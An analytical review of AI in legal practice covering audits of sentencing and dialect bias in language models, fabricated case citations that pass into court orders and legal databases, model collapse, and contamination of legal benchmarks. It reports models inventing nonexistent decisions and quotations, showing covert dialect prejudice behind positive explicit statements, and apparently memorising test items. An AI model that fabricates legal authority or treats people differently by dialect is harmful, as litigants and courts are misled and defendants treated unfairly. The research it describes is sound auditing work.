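The models were also poor at sentencing. Their sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, far more than most of the biases could account for, so removing the biases would not have made the models fit to sentence anyone.

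Hu and colleagues found no significant link between bias and a model's size, release date or country of origin. With only 15 models, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. All 16 came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized models without step-by-step reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. It does show that newer models were not automatically fairer during that year.

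Twelve models were tested at temperatures of both zero and one. At one, they were much more inconsistent but had fewer significant biases. Phi-4's inconsistency rose from 17% to 77%, while its number of significant results fell from 39 to 12. Some of the inconsistency at the higher temperature would occur even if the file stayed the same, and the measure does not subtract it.

The researchers suggest that randomness may hide bias, which seems right. Suppose a model adds an average of six months to women's sentences, then randomly shifts every sentence up or down by as much as two years. The six-month bias is still there but is harder to detect. Raising the temperature would therefore be a bad remedy, and it could also give two defendants with identical files very different sentences.

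### Dialect without any mention of race

Audits that name a person's race can miss prejudice that depends on other clues, such as dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave models written texts in African American English and Standardized American English instead of recordings.

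One set of texts contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation that kept the meaning. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". A second set contained unrelated tweets from Black and white users, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. No prompt mentioned race.

In the first of two imaginary trials, the models had to convict or acquit someone of an unspecified crime, with one of the texts as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In the second trial, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between a sentence of life and one of death. They sentenced 27.7% of the speakers of African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of the others.

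No court would decide a case on a tweet, so these rates do not predict what would happen in a real trial. The gaps are more informative because they appeared in nearly all the model families tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and are now of historical interest. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English could not adequately explain the results.

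When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but both models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy". An audit that tested only explicit statements about race would have passed both models.

### One appeal before judges, students and models

Human judges are also subject to such influences, so they are an uncertain standard for models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. Participants had to affirm or reverse a military leader's conviction for helping another army commit atrocities, in an appeal based on a real war crimes case.

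The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that the help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that required this proof and therefore favoured reversal, while others received one that did not. The defendant also varied. He was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. Sympathy for him should not have affected the legal question. (Because nationality and behaviour changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.)

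GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows its affirmance rate minus that of the judges and the students, in percentage points:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o minus judges | GPT-4o minus students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | +60 | +9 |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | −4 | +4 |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | −3 | +20 |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | −16 | +11 |

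GPT-4o affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction all 25 times when the precedent favoured affirming, while only about 40% of the judges did. This 60-point gap is the only statistically significant one. Overall, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-4o, which generally followed the precedent, as the students did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so reading those reasons would not have revealed its influence.

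Posner and Saran see GPT-4o's resemblance to students as a flaw, because few people would want students to replace judges. They argue that experienced judges sometimes depart from rules for good reasons. That may be true in general, but it is a weak defence of favouring a likeable defendant on a question about the elements of a crime.

GPT-4o affirmed more often than the students did, especially when the precedent favoured reversal. Appeals courts affirm most of the decisions they review, and Posner and Saran suspect that the training data led GPT-4o to treat affirming as the safe answer. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the votes of 25 judges, it predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions and 17 in the fourth, so the precedent made almost no difference.

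This explanation is a conjecture. Posner and Saran did not examine any training data, and the difference between GPT-4o and the students was not statistically significant. They offer other explanations, including that the model gave more weight to the defendant's wrongdoing than to the precedent, or had learned that judges on a panel influence each other.

They later repeated the experiment with newer models, several of which could read the full documents. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which may have removed subtle cues about the defendant. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as the judges had, and so did GPT-4.1 at one of two temperatures. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one temperature, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect at either. Most of the newer models still resembled the students more than the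 judges, but their reactions to the defendant varied too much to support a general claim about models.

### When a difference is lawful

An answer can change with the parties and still be fair, because the law often requires judges to consider facts about them. Treating every change as bias would therefore mislabel some correct decisions. Hu and colleagues excluded cases in which Chinese law makes the changed detail relevant. For instance, they did not test the effect of occupation on bribery and other crimes of public office, because holding the office is part of the offence. When they changed the defendant's age, they left out defendants under 18 or over 75.

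Some of their remaining labels are harder to classify. Higher courts tend to hear more serious cases, so a model may treat the court's level as a clue to how serious the crime was, but that is a poor reason for a longer sentence when the file already describes the crime. Remorse is hard to classify because many legal systems allow it to reduce a sentence, but it normally has no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime. Posner and Saran concede that a judge could conceivably treat later remorse as evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, although none of the judges gave that reason.

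Unlawful discrimination is also narrower than unfairness. A criminal sentence that depends on the season is arbitrary, but the season is not a protected trait like sex or race. A sentence that depends on the judge's savings is equally indefensible, but it does not single out any group of defendants. Dialect bias is closer to unlawful discrimination because dialect can stand in for race even when no one mentions it.

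Proving discrimination is a further obstacle. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a Black man's death sentence despite a statistical study linking race to death sentences in Georgia, because he had not proved purposeful discrimination in his own case. A counterfactual audit of a model can rerun a defendant's own file with only the race changed, which no statistical study of human judges can do. It is unclear whether a court would accept the result as proof of purposeful discrimination, since the software has no purposes of its own.

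### From a biased answer to biased data

An audit can show that a detail changed the model's answer, but not where the model learned to react to it. Hu and colleagues say the biases tend to mirror those of human courts, which would suggest that the model learned them from court records. Their detailed results support this only weakly.

In the detailed results, for example, six models gave women longer sentences, by roughly 4% to 11%, and three gave them shorter ones. The researchers nevertheless say that models with a significant gender effect generally treated women more leniently, as earlier research found human decision-makers do. They also cite evidence that Chinese courts punish people with rural household registration more harshly. Their own label instead compares local people with people from another province, and the models with significant results split evenly on which group they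 treated more harshly.

The training data may still be responsible, but not in such a simple way. GLM-4 gave women slightly shorter sentences and GLM-4 Flash gave them longer ones, although both models come from the same developer and probably learned from much of the same text. Models' outputs also changed with details that judgments seldom contain, such as sexual orientation. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that court records cannot be the only source. Novels, news and online arguments are other possible sources, and some effects may come from how a model handles an unusual statement in its input.

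Hofmann and colleagues have a stronger case that the bias comes from training data. Individual features of African American English triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. The web collections used for training contain mockery of the dialect, and other research has found that models pick up prejudices from such collections. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out open racism and train models to avoid it but do nothing comparable about prejudice against the dialect. This account fits the evidence well, but it is still an inference because they did not change the training data and measure the effect.

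As with the over-credited justices, accurate data alone could lead a model to favor affirming lower-court decisions, since most appeals do fail. Removing false or offensive text would not correct that preference, so a legal duty to examine data for bias, such as the one in the EU AI Act, cannot replace testing the model's answers.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Deleting personal details from a case file may not work if other parts of the file reveal the same information. When the two versions in an audit differ only in a sentence that reveals the defendant's sex, deleting that sentence makes them identical. In real files, names, pronouns and medical records can all reveal it too. The dialect experiments suggest that removing explicit mentions of race may help little, since the prompts never contained any. Rewriting a witness's words in standard English would hide the dialect but could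 change the testimony. Deletion can also remove facts that the judge must consider, such as the age of a minor.

Instructions in the prompt are easy to add, but their effects are hard to predict. Posner and Saran tried several to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges, but they did not test a simple instruction to be fair. When they told it to consider sympathy, the average gap between its affirmance rates and the judges' fell from 21 to 18 percentage points. The model still did not respond to sympathy, and it stopped responding significantly to precedent, so the small gain in resemblance came from following the law less closely.

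Another prompt asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The model then followed precedent more closely, which gives some support to the idea that the role of an appeals judge had encouraged it to affirm. But the prompt also introduced a sympathy effect in the opposite direction from the judges', making the model more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant.

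Further training can make a model's explicit statements about a group more favourable while barely changing its associations with the group's dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback about its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' explicit statements about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of their associations with African American English rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

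Balanced fine-tuning would address the problem more directly. It trains a model on pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail and have the same correct outcome. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects. They did not build such a dataset, so their results do not show how much it would help or whether the benefit would extend to details that the pairs do not cover.

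It might also make sentencing less accurate. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones tended to have a larger number of significant biases. The researchers see this as a trade-off, because a model that learns the patterns of real sentencing also learns its inequalities. But erratic models would produce the same correlation, because random answers are inaccurate and also make bias harder to detect. LFM 40B had the fewest significant biases at temperature zero and the largest average error, 111 months.

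Until someone tests these remedies on real case files, courts can at least use the audit as a check. A clerk could run a draft several times with the defendant described as a man and several times as a woman, then compare the results. This takes a few extra queries, but it can only catch bias linked to details the clerk thinks to change.

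## Invented court decisions that enter the legal record

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned them in *Mata v. Avianca* and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

When a brief cites an invented decision, a judge may repeat it in an order, and a legal publisher may add that order to its database. A search tool may then retrieve the order, or a developer may train a new model on it. Court documents and a law librarian's account show invented decisions getting as far as the database. Nobody appears to have shown a model repeating an invented case because it found or learned it in court records.

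### What the case count includes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and some rulings by judges who may have used AI themselves. It leaves out mere allegations and fake citations unrelated to AI. It also cannot include an invented case that nobody noticed, or one that a judge ignored without comment.

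Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Of the 1,058 American cases on the list in early June 2026, about 60% involved people without lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 logged partway through the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Better models could plausibly explain the fall, but the count would also drop if judges stopped writing about a familiar problem. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the total without knowing how many filings used AI.

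### From a brief to a judge's order

In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a husband notified his wife of the proceedings by publishing a notice, which the law allows only after a diligent search for the other party. The wife asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not searched hard enough. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court denied her request in an order that included two of them.

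The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order. Trial judges often ask one side to write up a ruling for signature, so an invented case in a lawyer's draft can easily end up in an order. The wife's side looked for the two cases and told the Court of Appeals that they did not exist. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this and instead filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were bogus. Seven of these cases did not exist, and four were real but had nothing to do with the argument.

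In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the appeals court that it could not meaningfully review an order based on cases that did not exist. The wife had supplied no transcript of the hearing. This would normally have defeated her appeal, because appeals courts presume that trial judges follow the law, but the fake citations rebutted that presumption. The court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed.

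The court only suspected that AI had produced the citations and made no finding about who or what had put them in the order. It noted that the 73% share of bogus citations was consistent with a Stanford finding that models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The resemblance is weak evidence because the Stanford figure measured wrong answers about real cases, and a brief's share of fake citations also depends on how much of it a person wrote or checked.

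Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of a federal case in California, admitted that fake citations in a brief had initially convinced him and that he "almost" put them in a similar order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). He could not verify some of the citations, and the law firms had to pay $31,100.

### Drafts from judges' own offices

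On June 30, 2025, the day of the Georgia ruling, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. It stated that courts had let three lawsuits proceed when they had dismissed them. It also contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and attributed statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. A lawyer for CorMedix listed the errors in a letter, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

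By then the ruling had been public for more than three weeks. Lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit cited it to support their case. After their opponents pointed out some of the errors, the lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. This is firm evidence that false statements in a ruling can spread to other litigation.

In a letter that October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. The office normally reviewed drafts several times and ran them through citation-checking software, but someone had filed this one before either step. The corrected August opinion, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (Neals, 2025), reached the same result. A footnote mentions that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but does not mention the false quotations or ChatGPT.

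Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order in July 2025, three days after issuing it. The original named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations from four people with no connection to the lawsuit, according to MeriTalk. These were errors about the case itself, not invented precedents. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court documents. Again, an early draft had gone out without the usual review. In both cases the judge's office confirmed that staff had used AI, so the evidence of AI use is stronger than in the Georgia case. Neither letter attributes the errors to the models' training data.

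Both judges removed the faulty text from public view so that nobody would rely on it. Senator Charles Grassley had asked them to put the originals back on the record for the sake of transparency, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Even after its removal, Wingate's original order survives as an exhibit to a later motion, where a person or program collecting court documents could still find it. Keeping a clearly marked copy on the record would probably prevent reliance and preserve transparency better than deletion.

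### The dog custody case

The longest documented chain began with a dispute between two former partners in San Diego over a dog named Kyra. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), the California Court of Appeal reconstructed the chain from the filings.

A friend sent Leslie Munoz, who had the dog, a blogger's Reddit article about pet custody. The article described *Marriage of Twigg* as a "watershed" 1984 California Supreme Court decision that required judges to consider the emotional well-being of the people involved. No such decision exists. The citation given for it, volume 34, page 926 of the official reports, belongs to a criminal case.

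Munoz cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the family court. Her lawyer, a cousin working for free, cited it and a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden*, supposedly from 1995, in a letter to the other side. The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986 and concerns financial support for a sick husband. After a hearing in September 2024, the court asked the lawyer for Joan Pablo Torres Campos, the other partner, to write up its decision. That lawyer included both false citations in the order, which went against her own client, and the commissioner who had heard the case signed it.

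Nobody told a court that the cases were invented until at least August 2025, when Torres's side was trying to revive his appeal. Munoz's lawyer replied that both were "valid, published precedents" and supplied two more false references and a false decision date for *Twigg*. She admitted that the case was fictitious only after the appeals court ordered her to produce a copy. She said she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's official record.

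James Mixon, an attorney at another California appeals court, calls this process "citation laundering" (Mixon, 2026). The lawyer's explanation supports the idea that a false citation gains credibility each time a document repeats it, although she had an obvious interest in blaming the record.

The appeals court ruled that relying on fictional cases was an error, but it upheld the order because Torres had lost the right to challenge it when his lawyer drafted it and raised no objection. Munoz's lawyer had to pay $5,000. The California order remains in force and still cites two invented cases, whereas the wife in the Georgia case got a new hearing.

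A model's role in this chain is less certain than the headlines suggest. Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers* traces both citations to the Reddit article, but the court linked only *Twigg* to it and described *Teegarden* as apparently AI-generated. Nobody established how *Twigg* got into the article, and either a model or the blogger may have invented it.

### From court rulings to legal databases

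At least one invented case has appeared in the main American legal databases. Judge Castel attached a copy of one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his 2023 ruling in *Mata*, with a watermark warning against citing it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the fake case and turned its citations into links. Within days, both companies replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

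The lasting damage seems to have been small. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, as a warning. Fake citations that use the volume and page number of a real case are a more persistent problem. Both databases have occasionally linked such a citation to the unrelated real decision, which can make the fake look genuine to a reader who does not open the link.

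### What a model might learn from the record

Anyone who adds recent court opinions to an open training collection such as the Common Pile also adds the invented cases those opinions discuss, including those the Georgia court listed by name and citation in an appendix.

Most of these opinions identify the cases as fake, so a model trained on them might learn that they are fake. Retrieval is more likely to cause errors because many systems split documents into short passages. The California opinion quotes the family court's order at length, and a search about pet custody could return the quotation without the nearby sentence that calls *Twigg* fictional. Lexis+ AI made a comparable mistake when it took the overruled abortion standard from a genuine opinion. That mistake makes the risk credible but does not show that any tool has repeated *Twigg*.

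The false details that Munoz's lawyer supplied may come closest to an example. She conceded she might have got information about the two cases from AI tools. If she asked a model about *Twigg*, it may have treated the case as real and made up the details, or it may have searched the web and found the Reddit article. The extra references and the date cannot have come from that article, because it did not contain them.

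Researchers could test for this kind of repetition by asking a model about an invented case with web search on and off, then comparing models trained before and after the case became public. A specific false detail, such as *Twigg*'s supposed decision date of July 5, 1984, would be a useful marker because a model would be unlikely to produce it by chance.

### One false case and general decline

People often connect invented citations with model collapse, the gradual decline of models trained on text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, fine-tuned the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. The models got worse over the generations, and rare content tended to disappear first.

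Chance alone can remove a rare legal rule from the data used to train later models. Suppose one court opinion in 1,000 applies a minority rule, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new opinions. The probability that none of them applies the rule is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a later model trained only on those opinions would have no examples of the rule.

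The important word is "only". When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept all the earlier text, adding each model's output to it. For a simple statistical model (linear regression), they worked out the error after n rounds, where E is the error of a model trained on the original data alone:

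replacing the data each time: error = E × n

adding to the data each time: error = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below 1.65 × E

Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Law is fairly well protected against this kind of decline because centuries of opinions written before ChatGPT remain available.

Adding human-written text does not correct a false citation. The 2,334 known cases are equivalent to less than 0.04% of the opinions in the Common Pile, far too few to make a model worse in general. But an answer about pet custody may depend on only a handful of documents, and one of them could be the opinion that quotes *Twigg*. Millions of genuine decisions on other subjects would not correct that answer. Finding and marking the false entry would, but it would not prevent model collapse.

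### Checking citations and marking fakes

Looking up a case's reference would have caught only some of the errors in these rulings and filings:

| Error | Check needed |
|---|---|
| Seven nonexistent cases in the Georgia brief | Look up the name and reference |
| *Twigg*, cited to the page of a real criminal case | Compare the name with the case at that reference |
| False quotations in the CorMedix opinion | Search the cited decision for the words |
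| Misstated outcomes in the CorMedix opinion, irrelevant cases in the Georgia brief | Read the cited decision |
| Strangers to the case in the Mississippi order | Compare the draft with the case file |

Software can do the first three cheaply. Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records, according to Hicks. These tools could help people like Munoz's lawyer, who had no paid subscription to a legal research service. GPT-5's many false alarms in the test described earlier suggest that reading the decision is harder to automate.

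Both federal judges already had checking software, so their main remedies were changes in procedure. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

Under California's standard for judges, in force since September 2025, those who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify the results. The standard might not have covered the dog custody order, which the other side's lawyer drafted. Eight days after its ruling, the appeals court added a note that judges must check citations in proposed orders even when they have not used AI themselves. The court had already recommended that the state consider formal rules on this. The amended opinion appears in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use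 of AI a Choice?*.

Publishers have started marking the affected rulings. In early June 2026, Westlaw had warnings on 797 cases and Lexis on 889, and both aim to avoid linking suspected fakes. Lexis also plans to label each fake by type, such as an invented case or a false quotation from a real one, according to UNC Law Library. The publishers add these warnings only to their own copies, so an opinion downloaded from a court's website doesn't include them. Anyone building an open dataset would have to add them again, perhaps using Charlotin's list to find the cases.

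## Legal tests whose answers were in the training data

A law firm choosing between two models may compare their scores on legal tests. Those scores can be misleadingly high because much of the material these tests draw on is public and may have been in the models' training data. Examiners release old questions with sample answers, candidates discuss them online, and courts and legislatures publish judgments and statutes.

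Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 questions on a 100-question test and can work out 60% of the rest. It will score 72 (30 + 0.6 × 70), but a firm that handles only new cases should expect it to be right about 60% of the time. A second model that has memorised none of the answers and can work out 68% would serve the firm better but rank lower on the test.

Test leakage can also occur when a model has never seen the test, because the input may reveal the answer. For example, a court's statement of the "facts" may hint at the outcome if the court wrote it after deciding the case. Keeping test questions secret prevents memorisation but not this kind of leakage.

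### The bar exam and text overlap

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known legal score of the early ChatGPT period. GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for human candidates, and scored about 297 of 400 points overall, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

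The multiple-choice questions came from past bar exams, and anyone can buy them. The essay questions came from the July 2022 exam, and state bars publish its questions along with good answers by real candidates. Katz and colleagues described no check for leakage in their preprint's methods section. In the journal version, they reported that OpenAI had checked every question and found none in GPT-4's training data.

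A text-overlap check usually begins by removing spaces and punctuation from both the test and the training data. A program then takes a few short passages, perhaps 50 characters long, from each question and searches the training data for them. If it finds a match, it flags the question. Researchers then compare the model's score on the whole test with its score on the unflagged questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) flags 0% of bar exam questions and 39% of questions on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, as overlapping with the training data. Yet GPT-4 scored 167 on the unflagged LSAT questions and 161 on the whole test. Either the overlap helped it little or the unflagged questions were easier. The share of flagged questions is therefore a poor guide to how much leakage has raised a score.

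A result of 0% is not conclusive either. Exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and discussions of a question, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that it also misses fragments of solutions. The search would probably miss a study website that changed the names in a bar question and explained the answer. In law, the method can also produce false positives, because a new question that quotes a statute will match every copy of that statute.

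*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that one must assume GPT-4 had seen all earlier bar questions and their answers. It also states that OpenAI's documentation is silent on whether anyone checked the bar exam, which the technical report contradicts. Still, only OpenAI could search the data, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that nobody outside can verify the result. (The same paper explains that the famous 90th-percentile ranking had a separate flaw, because it compared GPT-4 with February candidates, many of whom had already failed once.)

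*GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) reports that the June 2023 release of GPT-4 had training data up to September 2021. If the version that took the bar exam had the same cutoff, the July 2022 essay questions were too new to be in its training data. This reasoning does not apply to the multiple-choice questions, which came from earlier exams.

### LegalBench and the tax cases

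Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) assembled *LegalBench*, a set of 162 legal tasks from 36 sources, and tested 20 models on it. They recognised the risk of leakage and sorted the tasks by whether the material had been online before. About 100 tasks came from datasets that other researchers had published, others were original but already online, and the rest were new.

Readers can use this labelling to see which scores to distrust, but it does not measure leakage. It also went out of date quickly, because the project put its new tasks online too. The project's documentation lists fine-tuning models on the tasks as a possible use. A high LegalBench score from 2026 may therefore come from a model that was trained on the test tasks.

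SARA, one of the older datasets in LegalBench, is a set of 376 short American tax cases. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) used it to test for leakage without access to any training data. Their method is a variation on asking a model to complete test items.

In the simplest form of that method, researchers give a model the first half of a question and ask for the rest word for word. They can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. A model can work out the right answer from the law, but not the wrong answers an examiner invented. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that some commercial models have guessed hidden wrong options, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the test. Completing a quotation from a statute shows only that the model knows the statute.

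Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to recognise the original wording instead. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reword each SARA case in several ways without changing its meaning. A preliminary quiz offered only reworded versions and "none of the above", which revealed whether a model favoured certain positions, such as option A. The main quiz then placed the original in a position that the model tended to avoid. The researchers corrected the result for chance:

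κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model picked the original, and p_e is how often it picked the same position when the original was absent. If a model chose option C 10% of the time in the preliminary quiz and 73% of the time when the original was option C, κ would be (0.73 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 70%.

The researchers also changed the numbers in the cases, the numbers in the tax rules, or both, and recalculated the right answers. Unlike in a counterfactual audit, the right answer often changed too. The table shows the lowest κ for five models and their accuracy on 100 yes-or-no questions that require arithmetic:

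| Model | Lowest κ | Original test | New case numbers | New rule numbers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 67.1% | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 98% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-4.1 by 19 points on the original test but trails it by nine when both sets of numbers are changed. A buyer who relied on the original scores could choose the wrong model for this kind of work.

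The link to the training data is still an inference. A κ of 90% does not mean that Google trained Gemini on 90% of SARA. A capable model might identify the original wording of a case it had never seen, because the original reads more naturally than a machine's rewording. Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between κ and accuracy does not prove causation, so they built the altered tests.

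Those tests provide better evidence, but the false statements in the altered cases gave tax amounts only about 1% to 5% away from the right ones, so a drop in accuracy may be due to harder questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did not get worse, which counts against this explanation, although their accuracy was lower to begin with and had less room to fall.

The drop largely disappeared when the models only translated each case into a formal language and a conventional program applied hand-coded tax rules. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro scored between 96% and 98% on all four versions. On cases that needed no arithmetic, however, it scored 80% with this method and 92% when it answered directly.

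### Cases from before and after the cutoff

Researchers can also look for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on cases decided before and after its developer stopped collecting training data. The model cannot have learned the later judgments from that data.

In an invented example, a model's training data ends in December 2025. Researchers ask it 200 questions about cases from 2025 and 200 about cases from 2026, with web search switched off. Lawyers who have not seen the questions answer them too, using current lawbooks:

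| Cases | Questions | Model correct | Lawyers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200 | 176 (88%) | 85% |
| 2026, same law | 170 | 139 (82%) | 81% |
| 2026, law changed after the cutoff | 30 | 9 (30%) | 80% |

The model got 148 of the 200 newer questions right, or 74%, so its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the standard error of the difference is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 200), or about four points, which gives a margin of roughly eight points either way.

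But leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, which shrinks to six points without the 30 questions on changed law. The lawyers also scored four points lower on the newer cases where the law had not changed, which suggests that those cases were harder. That leaves about two points that leakage might explain, well within the margin of error. The model's main problem is outdated law, which a good search tool might fix.

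Comparing a model's accuracy on older and newer cases can also miss memorisation. If the newer cases were easier, accuracy could stay level even though the model had memorised the older ones. A 2026 appeal may repeat facts and arguments from a 2024 judgment that was in the training data, and a research tool with web search may find the appeal decision itself, whatever the model's cutoff.

The study of Polish medical exams applied the method to real models. The exam papers appeared online in April 2023, after the September 2021 cutoff of two of the models but before the December 2023 cutoff of a newer GPT-4. The researchers thought the newer model was unlikely to have learned the answers, because the answer keys were in separate zipped files. They also warned that candidates might have discussed questions online before the official release, so a publication date cannot fully rule out earlier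 exposure.

No detection method works reliably for every kind of leakage, model and training stage, according to a review of 55 studies described in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Agreement between several methods is more convincing than any single result.

### Facts written after the verdict

Researchers have long tried to predict court decisions from descriptions of the facts. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to do this and found that many used text from the final judgment. A program that reads a judgment and reports who won is classifying a known outcome, but a litigant deciding whether to sue needs a forecast from documents that exist before the hearing.

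A judgment can still reveal the outcome after the sentence announcing the verdict is removed, because judges choose which facts to mention, and how to word them, in light of their decision. Before a hearing about a deposit, for example, a file might record that the landlord claimed $900 for cleaning. The judgment might then say that the landlord "failed to establish" that the flat was dirty, which reveals that the landlord lost.

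*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The programs it tested received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts that was supposed to leave out the outcome. But at least one of two legal experts found clues to the outcome in 25.6% of a test set of 1,128 claims. Nearly all the standard classifiers did better on those claims.

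The team then examined a simple program that predicts outcomes from 5,000 three-word phrases. They used DeepSeek, a large language model, to mark 200 of these phrases as giveaways of the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". They scored predictions with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives wins, losses and other outcomes equal weight. The full program scored 62.3 out of 100. A version that used only the 200 giveaways scored 56.1, higher than the roughly 51 that law PhD students scored from the same summaries.

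Watson and colleagues removed the giveaway phrases from the data and retrained the program, which provides firmer evidence than most studies of leakage can offer. The score fell only to 61.6, and they conclude that judgments still contain useful information for prediction without such phrases.

That conclusion is too optimistic. The list of giveaways was unreliable, as DeepSeek agreed with a law professor on only 53% of 30 sampled phrases. Some real giveaways were probably not deleted. The list also included "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a wage claim, something a worker would write before any hearing. Most importantly, deleting phrases cannot restore facts that the judge left out.

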